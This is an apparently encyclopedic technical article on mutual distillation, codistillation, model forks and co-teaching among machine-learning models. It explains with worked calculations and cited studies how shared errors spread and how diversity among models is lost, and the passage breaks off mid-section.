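# How mutual distillation between related models can spread a shared error

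## What mutual distillation, model forks and shared errors are

Distillation is the training of one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to compress a large model, or an ensemble (a group of models whose predictions they averaged), into a small model that took less computation to run. In mutual distillation, two or more models train at the same time or in turns, and each uses the others as its teachers. Developers now do this with large language models, many of which started as copies of one another, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Copying outputs passes on mistakes as well as knowledge, and once every model in a group makes the same mistake, nobody can find it by comparing their answers.

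### Learning from another model's probabilities

A language model might have to complete the sentence "The bridge opened in" for a bridge that opened in 1932. For simplicity, this example treats each year as one token, the unit of text that the model predicts. The model gives every token a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. A training label for this sentence is just "1932". A teacher model's output might be 0.70 on 1932, 0.25 on 1931 and the rest spread over other years. A student model can train on all of these probabilities, which are called soft targets. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives the usual argument for soft targets, using images as the example. It says that high probability on several classes suggests a picture lies near the boundary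 between them, which the label alone doesn't show.

Trained networks tend to put almost everything on one answer, and then the soft targets hold little more than the label does. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), therefore divided the scores by a temperature τ greater than 1 before applying the softmax. Scores of 5, 3 and 0 give probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006 at τ = 1, and of 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15 at τ = 4. Their student trained on a weighted average of two losses, which one can write as

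loss = (1 − α) · H(label, student) + α · τ² · H(teacher, student)

Here H(a, b) = −Σ a · ln b is the cross-entropy, which is small when b puts its probability where a does, and α is the teacher's share of the loss. Both distributions in the teacher term use the temperature τ. The factor τ² compensates for the gradients from softened targets, which shrink roughly as 1/τ².

When the teacher is wrong, α strongly affects whether the student copies the error. Suppose the label is 1932, which is correct, but the teacher puts 0.8 on 1931 and 0.2 on 1932, and the temperature is 1. The loss is lowest when the student's distribution equals the weighted mixture of label and teacher, so the student's probability for 1932 ends at (1 − α) + 0.2α. With α = 0.5 this is 0.6, and the student favours the correct year. With α = 0.9 it is 0.28, and the student favours the wrong one. Some current pipelines drop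 the label term from this stage. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with twelve specialist teachers, where the distillation loss is the entire objective. This is equivalent to α = 1, so any correction against the facts has to happen earlier, while the teachers are training.

### The two directions of KL divergence

The usual measure of the gap between teacher and student is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it gives different values depending on which distribution comes first:

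forward KL = Σ teacher · ln(teacher / student)

reverse KL = Σ student · ln(student / teacher)

Each sum runs over all tokens. Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, reverse KL over the student's. (The cross-entropy H(teacher, student) above is forward KL plus a quantity that the student cannot change, so minimising one minimises the other.) With only two possible tokens, 1931 and 1932, the difference is easy to see:

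| Teacher (1931, 1932) | Student (1931, 1932) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the upper row, the student gives almost no probability to one of the two years that the teacher rates equally likely. Forward KL weights that year by the teacher's probability of one half, and it grows without limit as the student's probability for the year approaches zero. Reverse KL weights it by the student's probability of 0.01 and can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69, here. In the lower row, the student spreads its probability where the teacher is nearly certain, and reverse KL gives the larger penalty. This is why the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, calls reverse KL "mode-seeking", because it favors a student that concentrates its probability where the teacher is confident. Both measures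 are zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the direction matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly, or when training stops before it does.

Distillation methods also differ in which model writes the text on which the two models' predictions are compared. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contrasts classical distillation, which applies forward KL to a fixed set of text from the teacher, with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, usually under reverse KL. Other combinations are possible. *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the teacher's distribution first in its loss, as in forward KL, but computes the loss on text from the student.

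*Influence-Directed Distillation* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of on-policy distillation that takes less compute. It needs the teacher's probability only for the token that the student wrote, and it scores that token as ln(teacher) − ln(student). In the upper row of the table, the student writes 1931 in 99 cases out of 100 and gets a score of −0.68, so training lowers the probability of 1931 a little. In the remaining case, it writes 1932 and gets +3.91, so training raises the probability of 1932 strongly. The average score is −0.64, which is the reverse KL with its sign flipped.

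### Codistillation and deep mutual learning

Mutual distillation goes back to image classifiers and small language models of 2017 and 2018. In *Large Scale Distributed Neural Network Training Through Online Distillation*, Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018) found that their language model trained no faster on 256 graphics processors than on 128. They used the extra processors to train a second copy of the model and had the two copies teach each other. They named the method codistillation and defined it by three conditions: all the models have the same architecture, they train on the same dataset, and they start teaching each other before any of them has converged.

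1. Burn-in. For a set number of steps each copy draws training examples and updates its weights on the ordinary label loss. The copies exchange nothing. At this stage their predictions are of little use as targets and may do harm, and the delay keeps the copies different for longer.
2. Exchange. Each copy draws an example and computes its label loss as before. It then takes the predictions of all the other copies on that same example, averages them, and adds a second term to its loss for the gap between this average and its own prediction. Only its own weights change in the update.
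3. The copies go on taking turns until they converge. Any one of them can then serve as the finished model.

For copy *i* the loss during the exchange is

loss of *i* = φ(label, prediction of *i*) + ψ(average prediction of the others, prediction of *i*)

where φ is the label loss and ψ can be any measure of disagreement. Anil and colleagues used the cross-entropy, with the average as a soft target.

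The other models' predictions don't have to be up to date. Each group of machines occasionally saves a checkpoint, a stored copy of its weights, and the other groups load the latest one and compute its predictions locally. In one set-up, Anil and colleagues used checkpoints tens of thousands of updates old with little or no loss of quality. In another, with large batches, a delay of 50 updates (about 800,000 examples) did no harm, and longer delays slowed learning slightly. Old predictions are more usable than old weights because an output means the same thing in every copy. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so a particular hidden weight doesn't have the same meaning in each.

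With codistillation, two groups of 128 processors reached the single group's best error on web text in half as many steps. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, codistillation reached 75% accuracy in 5,250 steps, with the exchange switched on after 3,000, while ordinary training took 7,250. The two groups normally trained on different random parts of the dataset, and codistillation then did much better than ordinary training. When Anil and colleagues trained both groups on the same part, it did only slightly better. Each copy was evidently gaining information from the other about text it had never seen. A mistake can spread the same way, because the exchange term contains no label and treats wrong and right predictions alike.

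Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Mutual Learning*, had independently developed a method closely related to this one. Their networks exchange predictions on every small batch of examples from the start of training, without burn-in or old checkpoints, and may have different architectures. Each network minimises its label loss plus the forward KL from its peer's prediction to its own. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a MobileNet (a compact image network) scored 73.65% alone, and two trained together scored 76.21% and 76.10%. Even a large network improved slightly, from 78.69% alone to 78.96% when trained with a small one that scored only 68.99% alone.

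Zhang and colleagues asked why untrained networks that learn from each other don't simply reinforce each other's errors. They answered that the labels mostly guide the training, while the peers add information about the next most likely classes. That is a fair answer for a dataset with correct labels, but the labels don't protect against shared errors on questions they get wrong or don't cover.

With more than two networks, codistillation and deep mutual learning both pull each model towards the average of its peers, so the difference between them doesn't matter for tracing errors. Codistillation averages the peers' predictions first, whereas deep mutual learning measures the KL to each peer separately and averages the results. Each update leaves the peers' predictions fixed, so the two losses differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student, and their gradients are identical.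 Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that a single averaged teacher worked worse. They suggested that averaging made the teacher too sure of the true class, but since the gradients are the same, something outside the formulas must have produced the gap, perhaps a detail of the code or noise between runs.

### Forks and lineages

The networks in those studies started from separate random weights, but language models that teach each other in 2026 are often forks, which developers make by further training a copy of another model's weights. In one common arrangement, a developer forks a general model several times, trains each fork to specialise in a field such as mathematics or coding, and distils the specialists back into a single model. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, write that frontier developers increasingly work this way. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash,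 GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models whose training distils several teachers into one student. The *DeepSeek-V4* report (2026) describes using more than ten teachers.

Within one round of this process, frozen specialists teach the student but don't learn from it, so it is mutual distillation only in a loose sense. The student influences the specialists when it becomes the starting point for the next set, as it did in the second round that Ma and colleagues ran. Gu and colleagues use a fully mutual version, in which forks of one base model alternate between reinforcement learning (training by reward) in their own fields and distillation from each other. In *Be My Tutor*, Byeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) had two models built on Qwen3-8B tutor each other in words, taking turns commenting on each other's answers.

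A model's lineage is the record of which weights it started from and which models taught it. This record is rarely a simple tree. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), five specialists descend from one open model for text and images, but only two of them, for reading printed text and for operating screen interfaces, passed through intermediate checkpoints with training in several fields. Liang and colleagues started their student from the plain average of seven sets of weights, those of the original checkpoint and its six specialists. Some teachers contribute no weights. Ma and colleagues trained the checkpoint from which all their specialists came on instruction-following examples with answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. That makes gpt-oss-120b a teacher of the whole family, though a list of starting weights would omit it.

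### One wrong date, three histories

In the bridge example, three assistants answer that the bridge opened in 1931. They could have come to share this error in any of three ways.

- Inheritance: all three are forks of one base model that already had 1931. Their later training, in law, medicine and code, never touched the bridge.
- Common data: the assistants have unrelated base models, but each of these trained on the same web page, and the page has the wrong year.
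- Teaching: one assistant had the error. The other two had 1932, or no firm answer, until they trained on its outputs.

Whether the error came from inheritance, distillation or common data, all three assistants answer 1931, so a majority vote picks that year with what looks like independent support. Comparing their probabilities doesn't identify the cause either, because forks can keep similar probabilities from their shared starting weights, distillation makes probabilities similar on purpose, and models trained on the same page may also end up with similar ones. The causes leave different evidence in the models' history. If the error was inherited, the base model also answers 1931. If it came from distillation, checkpoints of the two students from before the distillation don't. If it came from common data, the wrong year appears in a document that all three developers used. Checking any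 of this requires the lineage and the training data, and someone with access only to the finished assistants has neither.

Two models trained on the same page won't necessarily make the same error, though. Anil and colleagues point out that two networks with the same architecture and training data can score alike and still make different mistakes, especially on unusual examples. The opening year of an obscure bridge is such an example. Random starting weights and the order of the data account for much of that variation. Forks start from the same weights, so an inherited error is present in all of them from the first step. Models can also share an error by chance. Two models that guess independently will seldom pick the same wrong year, but if both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they have given the same answer.

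The histories can also combine. For example, a base model learns the wrong date, 1931, from the web page, and its forks inherit it. Further training corrects the date in one fork, but a round of mutual distillation then pulls that fork back towards its siblings' average answer, which is still 1931.

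## What mutual training does to individual errors and to common ones

If the fork in the last example had been wrong about the bridge and its siblings right, the pull towards their average would have corrected its mistake instead of causing it. The effect of mutual training on an error therefore depends on how many of the models have it. A model's individual error is the part of its error that its peers don't share, and the common error is the part that all the models have. A short calculation gives the size of the effect on each.

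### A linear model of the pull between peers

The calculation is this reference's own. It takes N models and one question, and measures each model's error e as the excess probability it gives to a wrong answer, here 1931. Model i would end with error d_i if it trained on its own data alone. Training pulls it towards d_i with strength a, and with strength b towards p_i, the average error of its N − 1 peers:

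rate of change of e_i = a · (d_i − e_i) + b · (p_i − e_i)

The two pulls balance when e_i = (a · d_i + b · p_i) / (a + b). This is the mixture of label and teacher that minimised the distillation loss in the previous section, with α = b/(a + b). The formula is therefore exact for cross-entropy at temperature 1, provided the network is flexible enough to fit each question separately.

Averaging the equation over all N models removes the second term, since the peer averages have the same mean as the errors themselves. The group's mean error comes to rest at the mean of the d_i, exactly where it would have been without any exchange. The differences between models do change. Because p_i leaves out model i, p_i − e_i equals −N/(N − 1) times the distance of e_i from the group mean. Solving for that distance gives

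distance of e_i from the mean = r · (distance of d_i from the mean), where r = a / (a + bN/(N − 1))

With four models and a = b = 1, r is 3/7. Suppose one model's data would lead it to put 0.8 on the wrong year, 1931, and the other three would put nothing there. The mean stays at 0.2. The misinformed model ends at 0.2 + 3/7 · 0.6 = 0.46, so it slightly favours 1932, but its three peers end with 0.11 on 1931. If three models start at 0.8 and one at 0, the mean is 0.6. The three wrong models improve a little, to 0.69, while the correct one gets worse, going from 0 to 0.34. If all four start at 0.8, they stay there because their predictions already match.

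Suppose that, over many questions, the errors d_i are independent with mean zero and variance 1, where a negative error is a probability that is too low. The mean of four such errors has variance 1/4, which the exchange does not change. Each error's distance from that mean has variance 3/4, which the exchange multiplies by r² = 9/49. Each model's error variance is then 1/4 + 9/49 · 3/4 = 0.388. The covariance between two models' errors is 1/4 − 9/49 · 1/4 = 0.204, so the error correlation is 0.204/0.388 = 0.53. The table repeats the calculation for other strengths of the pull between peers, with a = 1 throughout.

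| Peer pull b | r | Error variance of one model | Error variance of the group average | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.98 |

Mutual training improves each model a lot but doesn't improve the group average. At b = 9, every model is about as good as the average of all four was before training, and averaging them again adds almost nothing. This is good for a developer who plans to deploy one model but bad for one who compares several models' answers to catch mistakes, since even at b = 1, averaging the four models is only about as useful as averaging 1.6 independent ones.

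If all four models also have an identical common error with variance 1, each model's total error variance starts at 2 and the correlation between their errors at 0.5. After mutual training with b = 1, the total is 1.39 and the correlation 0.87. The common error is unchanged, since no value of b reduces it, and it now makes up 72% of each model's error variance instead of half.

The two kinds of error also change at different speeds. Differences between models shrink at the rate a + bN/(N − 1), but the group mean moves towards its resting point only at the rate a. With a weak pull from the data, a = 0.1 and b = 1, these rates are 1.43 and 0.1. If a group of forks starts with an inherited error that its data would eventually correct, differences between the forks fade about 14 times as fast as that error, so the forks agree with one another long before the error is corrected.

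*Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (2023) finds a similar limit for a different kind of variance, the noise in individual training steps. Distillation reduces this noise only partly, probably because the teacher term shifts the loss away from the true outputs. Making the reduction complete requires a correction from outside the teacher, which the paper takes from the original loss.

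### Groups without labels and groups with a hub

Without true labels, a = 0 and each model learns only from its peers. The group's mean error stays constant while the differences between models shrink to zero, so every model ends with the mean of the starting errors. In the bridge example, if one model in four is wrong, all four end up assigning a probability of 0.2 to 1931, the wrong year, and answer correctly. If three are wrong, all four end up at 0.6 and answer 1931, including the one that started with the right year.

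Morris DeGroot proposed this kind of averaging in 1974 as a model of how people reach agreement. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) describes when such a group converges and when it also learns the truth, which depends on who listens to whom. One sufficient condition is a form of egalitarianism in the network. The opposite case is a hub, a model that all the others learn from but that doesn't learn from them. The others move towards the hub's error until they match it exactly, whatever they started with. If the hub puts 0.8 on 1931 and three other models put nothing on it, all four end at 0.8, where equal exchange would have ended at 0.2. Having the hub learn a little from the others doesn't help much. If it learns from their average one ninth as strongly as they learn from it, its starting error still has a weight of 90% in the final answer. At equal strength the weight is 50%, which is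 twice the hub's share of a group of four.

True labels reduce the hub's effect but don't remove it. When a = b, each learner's error ends up halfway between the error from its own data and the hub's. Averaging a great many learners cancels their individual errors but leaves half of the hub's error. In the group without a hub, the error variance of the average falls as 1/N.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) represents a group of models as a directed graph, in which each learner trains on the pooled outputs of the models that point to it. A model that doesn't train on any other model's outputs, such as a frozen teacher, keeps its parameters, and the paper treats it as a stable data source. This stability is useful, but if the teacher has a date wrong, it will supply the same wrong date every time.

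Real training also adds noise, which can move the mean away from its starting value in a way the calculation leaves out. With a = 0, nothing brings the mean back after a random error, so these errors add up. *Consensus and Disagreement* (2023), a study of people who exchange opinions, finds the same problem when everyone simply averages, as errors in transmission accumulate until opinions drift without limit. People can limit the damage by keeping some weight on their own first signal, though they risk trusting it too much. The original data can play the same role for models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reviews experiments in which models trained on generated text or images, and notes that error stayed bounded when developers kept the original dataset and added the generated data to it. Most of that research concerned models learning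 from their own earlier versions, and the review found little on the long-term effects of models training on each other's data.

Better reasoning wouldn't make agreement reliable either. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) cites an older result about ideal Bayesian reasoners, who update perfectly on whatever they hear. If they share only their beliefs, they may agree on a less accurate answer than if they had shared their observations. Distillation passes on the teacher's output distribution, which is a belief in this sense, but not the document from which the teacher learned the date, which is an observation.

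Theoretical models of distillation across a network of learners give much the same result with fewer assumptions about the learners. *Decentralized Learning with Multi-Headed Distillation* considers image classifiers that each have private data and a sequence of output layers, or heads. The first head learns from the private data, and each later head learns from the earlier heads of all the models, including its own. When the network bodies are fixed and the attraction between models is weak, the equation for the output weights resembles nonlinear diffusion, with information spreading between models as heat spreads along a bar. The trivial steady state is one in which all the models are identical. Models with different bodies generally can't reach it, so some disagreement may remain.

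In that study, the later heads were much more accurate than the first on the data common to all the models, but somewhat less accurate on their own model's private data. In one experiment with eight classifiers, each with its own 250 favoured classes from ImageNet, the first head reached 72.5% on its model's private data and 32.7% on the common data. The fourth head after it reached 63.4% and 54.5%.

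None of these models lets an error grow, because averaging can't produce a value more extreme than its inputs. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, allow for growth. In their model people pass errors to each other and take in the errors of an AI system, which retrains on what people believe. A share μ of what people take in comes from the AI. Errors that come from other people get multiplied by an amplification factor k, and checking or forgetting removes a share δ of the total. If everyone has the same error, their equations imply that errors die out when

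(1 − δ) · ((1 − μ) · k + μ) < 1

and grow when the left side exceeds 1. With δ = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, it is 0.90 for k = 1 and 1.035 for k = 1.3. The group without labels sits exactly on the border, since k = 1 and δ = 0 make the left side 1. Bos and Bosi have societies in mind, and their equations are an approximation for small errors. But training has amplifiers too, and the majority vote is a simple one.

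### When every model adopts the majority's answer

Developers often train on hard labels, which contain one answer and no probabilities. If they choose the label by majority vote, a 60% majority for 1931 becomes a training target of 100% for 1931.

Five models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong on 30% of them, independently of the others. All five then train until they always give the majority's answer.

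| Models wrong before the vote | Share of questions | Models wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | 0 |
| 1 | 36.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 0 |
| 3 | 13.2% | 5 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 5 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 5 |

The vote reduces the models' average error from 30% to 16.3%. It corrects 19.6 percentage points of error but adds 5.9 points of new error, in models that had the right answer and were in the minority. The share of questions that all five models get wrong rises from 0.24% to 16.3%, a 67-fold increase.

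Mutual training also makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Before training, the five models were unanimous on 17% of the questions and wrong on 1.4% of those. After training, they were unanimous on every question and wrong on 16.3%. Someone who had learned to trust unanimous answers from the original models would then be relying on answers that are wrong more than ten times as often.

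A developer without labels might try to find the worst of several models by counting how often each disagrees with the consensus. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) gives a formula for what this count measures when there are two possible answers:

disagreement = (model's error) + (consensus error) − 2 · (error that both share)

In the example, a typical model disagrees with the majority on 25.4% of questions. Of two other models compared with the same majority, one is wrong on 30% of questions, including all of the 16.3% that the majority gets wrong, so it disagrees on 30 − 16.3 = 13.7%. The other is wrong on only 20%, all of them questions that the majority gets right, so it disagrees on 20 + 16.3 = 36.3%. A developer who drops the model that disagrees most would drop the more accurate one, which is also the only one of the two that could correct the majority.

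The weakest assumption here is that the models err independently. Suppose they are wrong 20% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 60% of the time on the hard remaining quarter. Their average error is still 30%. On the hard quarter, the vote raises the error from 60% to 68.3%, because each model is more likely to be wrong than right. Over all questions, the vote lowers the error only to 21.4%, and all the models are wrong on 2% of questions even before they train together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows how much such dependence can matter when language models judge the outputs of other models. In up to 28% of its comparisons between two systems, a test that counted every judge's vote as independent evidence found a significant difference, while a test that allowed for correlated votes found none.

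The vote does better on questions like the bridge's opening year, where independent errors seldom coincide, though an inherited error can still win.

### What both calculations leave out

Both calculations treat each question separately. A real network uses the same weights for all questions, so learning the date of one bridge may change its answer about another, and a model might learn a peer's method rather than its answer. The calculations also hold the original data fixed and give every peer the same influence. In practice, one model may be much more confident than the rest or far ahead in training.

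The most important assumption is probably that the group mean changes only in response to data. Dhayalkar (2026) tested this in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* on eight language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model received a stated belief in a claim, as a percentage, and then saw a peer's belief. Dhayalkar read its revised belief from the probabilities of the next digits. Averaging would put the new belief between the old one and the peer's. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the updates fell outside that range, and 5% to 24% moved away from the peer. When two models exchanged beliefs, their mean shifted by 0.07 to 0.25 on average.

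These shifts determined each group's final belief. Groups of twelve copies of Qwen2.5-7B finished with an average belief in false claims of 0.73, and groups of Gemma-3-4B with 0.79, while groups of Llama-3.1-8B finished with 0.14. Changing which copies talked to each other moved the final belief by at most 0.11. In larger simulations, which used a fitted rule instead of the models, the two smallest models reached the same final belief whether they started at a mean of 0.3 or 0.7.

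The simulations are also evidence against the hub result, at least for conversation. Dhayalkar fixed up to 10% of the agents at a belief of 0.95 in the true answer. If the other agents had moved halfway towards a randomly chosen agent each round, a fixed tenth of the group would have pulled the rest nearly four fifths of the way to 0.95 within the 30 rounds. In the simulations, the fixed agents shifted the mean belief by at most 0.15 and mostly prevented agreement.

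All this concerns models that read each other's messages while their weights stay fixed. In distillation, a cross-entropy loss pulls a student towards its teacher's probabilities, so repulsion is less likely. A steady drift seems more plausible, and could come from a loss that favours confident answers, for example. If a drift g is added to each model's rate of change in the linear model, the mean settles g/a away from where the data would put it. A drift of 0.01 shifts the mean by 0.01 when a = 1 and by 0.2 when a = 0.05. Weak labels therefore leave a group vulnerable to small biases in the training method, as well as to the errors it started with.

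### Co-teaching and the hope that a peer filters errors

Researchers on noisy labels ran into these problems with image classifiers in 2018 and 2019. Their datasets contained many wrong labels, and they hoped that a second network could stop the first from learning them. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, trained two networks with the same architecture and different random starting weights:

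1. Both networks compute their loss on each example in a small batch, using the given labels, right or wrong.
2. Each network selects the examples with the smallest loss. These are the likeliest to have correct labels, since networks learn clean and easy patterns first and memorise wrong labels later.
3. Each network then updates its weights on the examples that its peer selected.

Over the first ten passes through the data, the share of examples that each network keeps falls from 100% to one minus the noise rate. The networks exchange only their choice of examples, not their predictions, so this isn't distillation, but the reasoning about errors is the same. Han and colleagues argued that when one network lets a wrong label through, its peer "will attenuate this error due to its robustness". They compared the method to students checking each other's exam papers because they overlook their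 own mistakes.

The right control for testing whether a peer helps is a single network that selects its own small-loss examples. The Co-teaching paper uses a method called MentorNet for this. The two methods were compared on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When 45% of the labels in each class were changed to one particular wrong class (pair flipping), MentorNet reached 58.1% accuracy and Co-teaching 72.6%. Co-teaching was also ahead when the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other classes, but by much less: 74.0% against 71.1% with half of the labels wrong, and 82.3% against 80.8% with a fifth wrong.

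On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 45% pair flipping, adding a peer affected accuracy less than changing the number of examples dropped. The peer raised accuracy from 80.9% to 87.6%. Dropping a quarter more examples than the noise rate called for raised it further, to 97.9%, while dropping half as many as the noise rate called for lowered it to 66.7%. The experiments assumed that the noise rate was known, and Han and colleagues left a theoretical guarantee to future work.

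Several of the same researchers soon found a weakness in Co-teaching. In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) measured the difference between the two networks' output probabilities on MNIST over ten trials and found that it shrank steadily during training. The networks differed at first only because of their random starting weights. Once their outputs had converged, each network received from its peer the same examples it would have chosen itself, so Co-teaching became a form of self-training. Individual errors had become common ones, which a peer can't filter out.

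Their remedy, Co-teaching+, adds one step. Both networks first predict labels for the whole batch and discard every example on which they agree. They then select small-loss examples from the remainder and exchange them as before. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes and half the labels randomly wrong, this raised accuracy from 37.1% to 41.2%. With 45% pair flipping, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 27.4% to 26.5%. An earlier method that trained on all disagreements, without the small-loss selection, reached only 22.6% in the first test. Wrong labels are common among the examples on which two networks disagree, so a network that trains on all of those examples learns many wrong labels.

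In *Agreement or Disagreement in Noise-tolerant Mutual Learning?* (2022), Liu, Jiang and colleagues studied how much disagreement two networks should keep. They measured disagreement by adding the KL divergences between the networks' predictions in both directions. With Co-teaching, the divergence fell while accuracy rose, and the pair did better than two networks trained separately. But when they plotted accuracy against divergence, accuracy first rose and then fell. They concluded that mutual training needs some disagreement, and built MLC, which pushes the two networks' weights apart and corrects the labels during training. They compared it with Co-teaching, Co-teaching+ and JoCoR, which does the reverse of Co-teaching+ and pulls the two networks' predictions together. The table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten passes.

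| Method | 20% wrong at random | 40% wrong at random | 20% pair flipping | 45% pair flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 65.0 | 45.1 | 70.7 | 44.1 |
| Co-teaching | 74.1 | 69.4 | 73.6 | 52.8 |
| Co-teaching+ | 69.8 | 51.1 | 67.6 | 41.3 |
| JoCoR | 82.2 | 76.9 | 80.7 | 45.1 |
| MLC | 84.5 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 64.2 |

Co-teaching+ does worse than plain Co-teaching in every column of the results table. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors, it reached 58.8% accuracy, against 68.5% for Co-teaching and 64.7% for an ordinary network with no protection against those errors. Liu and colleagues suspect that too few clean examples remain after removing those on which the two networks agree.

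JoCoR's results fit the linear model fairly well. Random wrong labels scatter over nine other classes, so the two networks seldom share an error and pulling them together helps. Heavy pair flipping pushes both networks towards the same wrong class, and here JoCoR falls behind Co-teaching by almost eight points. On MNIST, however, JoCoR leads by 90.2% to 88.4%, so the pattern isn't consistent. The case for deliberate disagreement is also uncertain. MLC, which keeps its networks apart, scores highest throughout the table, but it also corrects labels, and these comparisons can't separate the two effects. On Clothing1M, MLC scored 69.8% and JoCoR, which draws its networks together, scored 69.79%.

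*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* proves that, for two classes, label noise can create a shared bias if it affects one class more than the other, but not if it affects both equally. A held-out test set with the same kind of wrong labels won't reveal the bias, because the biased classifier scores best on it.

Some later methods let the networks rewrite labels, which brings them closer to distillation. DivideMix uses two networks and replaces labels that look wrong with predictions. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tracked its corrections on CIFAR-10 with 90% random label noise and found that wrong corrections made up a large part of the dataset throughout training. The second network had not prevented confirmation bias, in which confident wrong predictions become training targets that make the next predictions more confident. Wrong corrections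 were much rarer with Chen and colleagues' own method, which keeps a share of the original label in every target and sets that share from the peer's loss. This acts like the pull *a* in the linear model.

### Work since 2025

Researchers still train pairs of networks to handle noisy labels, but they now plan for the two networks becoming alike. *Imbalanced Medical Image Segmentation with Pixel-dependent Noisy Labels* (2025) notes that different starting weights guarantee different predictions only at the beginning, and adds a loss term to keep the two branches different. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025), which works on text, also gives its two models different sequence lengths and input features. In *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026), Co-teaching uses the number of predictions on which the two networks differ to set the share of examples dropped from each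 batch. This removes the need to know the noise rate, but the signal disappears once both networks have learned the same wrong label.

For language models, the closest recent experiments train one model on the majority vote among its own answers. These answers all come from a single set of weights, so they are less independent than those of the five models in the calculation. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that such training can improve a model at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own labels. *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026) shows the same pattern on problems from a mathematics contest. Training on consensus alone raised accuracy early, but then produced the largest late decline of any method compared. A version that also used the minority's solutions declined more gradually, without using any correct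 answers. Using correct answers to remove false consensus made training more stable still, though peak accuracy was hardly higher.

In another experiment there was hardly any early gain to lose. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) asks a model about several redrawn versions of the same figure and trains it on the majority's answer. According to its theory, this makes the model give its most common answer more often without changing which answer that is, so it can help only where the common answer is already right. In all five runs the accuracy of the majority's answer fell, by 3.6 to 21.2 points on the families of questions used in training and by 10.4 to 27.2 points on others. On the training families, agreement between versions also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. (On the other families it became a better one, even as accuracy fell.)

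The survey also describes TTRL-Guard, which tries to intervene earlier, before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. It monitors the distribution of votes for signs that correct answers are disappearing. The timing matters because a correct minority of two in five can still win a later vote, but once none of the answers is correct, more voting won't recover the right one.

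## How much diversity is lost when models train together

The linear model of the pull between peers predicts that mutual training makes each model better and the models more alike. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly in image classifiers. Most of them wanted an accurate model, or one whose predictions didn't change when it was retrained, rather than to study shared errors, so the amount of disagreement that remains must be calculated from their results.

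### Image classifiers that learn from an average

In *Online Knowledge Distillation with Diverse Peers*, Chen, Mei and colleagues (2019) argued that networks in earlier group methods all learned from much the same average, and so soon became too alike to learn much from each other. They measured diversity as the Euclidean distance between two networks' predictions (the square root of the summed squared differences between their class probabilities), averaged over all pairs in the group. The networks shared their early layers and trained on CIFAR-100. As an upper bound on diversity, they used networks of the same design that learned from the labels alone.

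In every group the distance started near zero, probably because untrained networks rate all classes about equally, and then climbed quickly. It soon dropped fast in the groups that used two existing methods, CL-ILR, in which networks learn from the plain average of the group, and ONE, in which they learn from a shared weighted average. Halfway through training, a lower learning rate let the distance rise again slowly. The study plots these distances without giving values. Its error rates are more informative, because averaging networks' predictions helps only to the extent that the networks make different mistakes. The table gives error rates in percent for groups of four.

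| Network and method | One network, on average | Averaged predictions | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, labels only | 27.84 | 23.74 | 4.10 |
| ResNet-32, ONE | 26.50 | 24.90 | 1.60 |
| ResNet-32, CL-ILR | 27.44 | 27.01 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-110, labels only | 23.54 | 20.18 | 3.36 |
| ResNet-110, ONE | 21.67 | 20.14 | 1.53 |
| ResNet-110, CL-ILR | 21.56 | 20.19 | 1.37 |

With both ResNet-32 and ResNet-110, exchange improved the single network and removed more than half of the gain from averaging. The ResNet-110 results match the linear model closely, since the averaged predictions are about equally good with and without exchange. With ResNet-32, exchange made the averaged predictions worse, which the linear model doesn't predict. A third architecture, VGG-16, gained only 0.19 points from averaging without exchange, so there was little gain for exchange to remove.

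The remedy that Chen and colleagues proposed gives each network its own target. Three of the four networks act as peers and the fourth as a leader:

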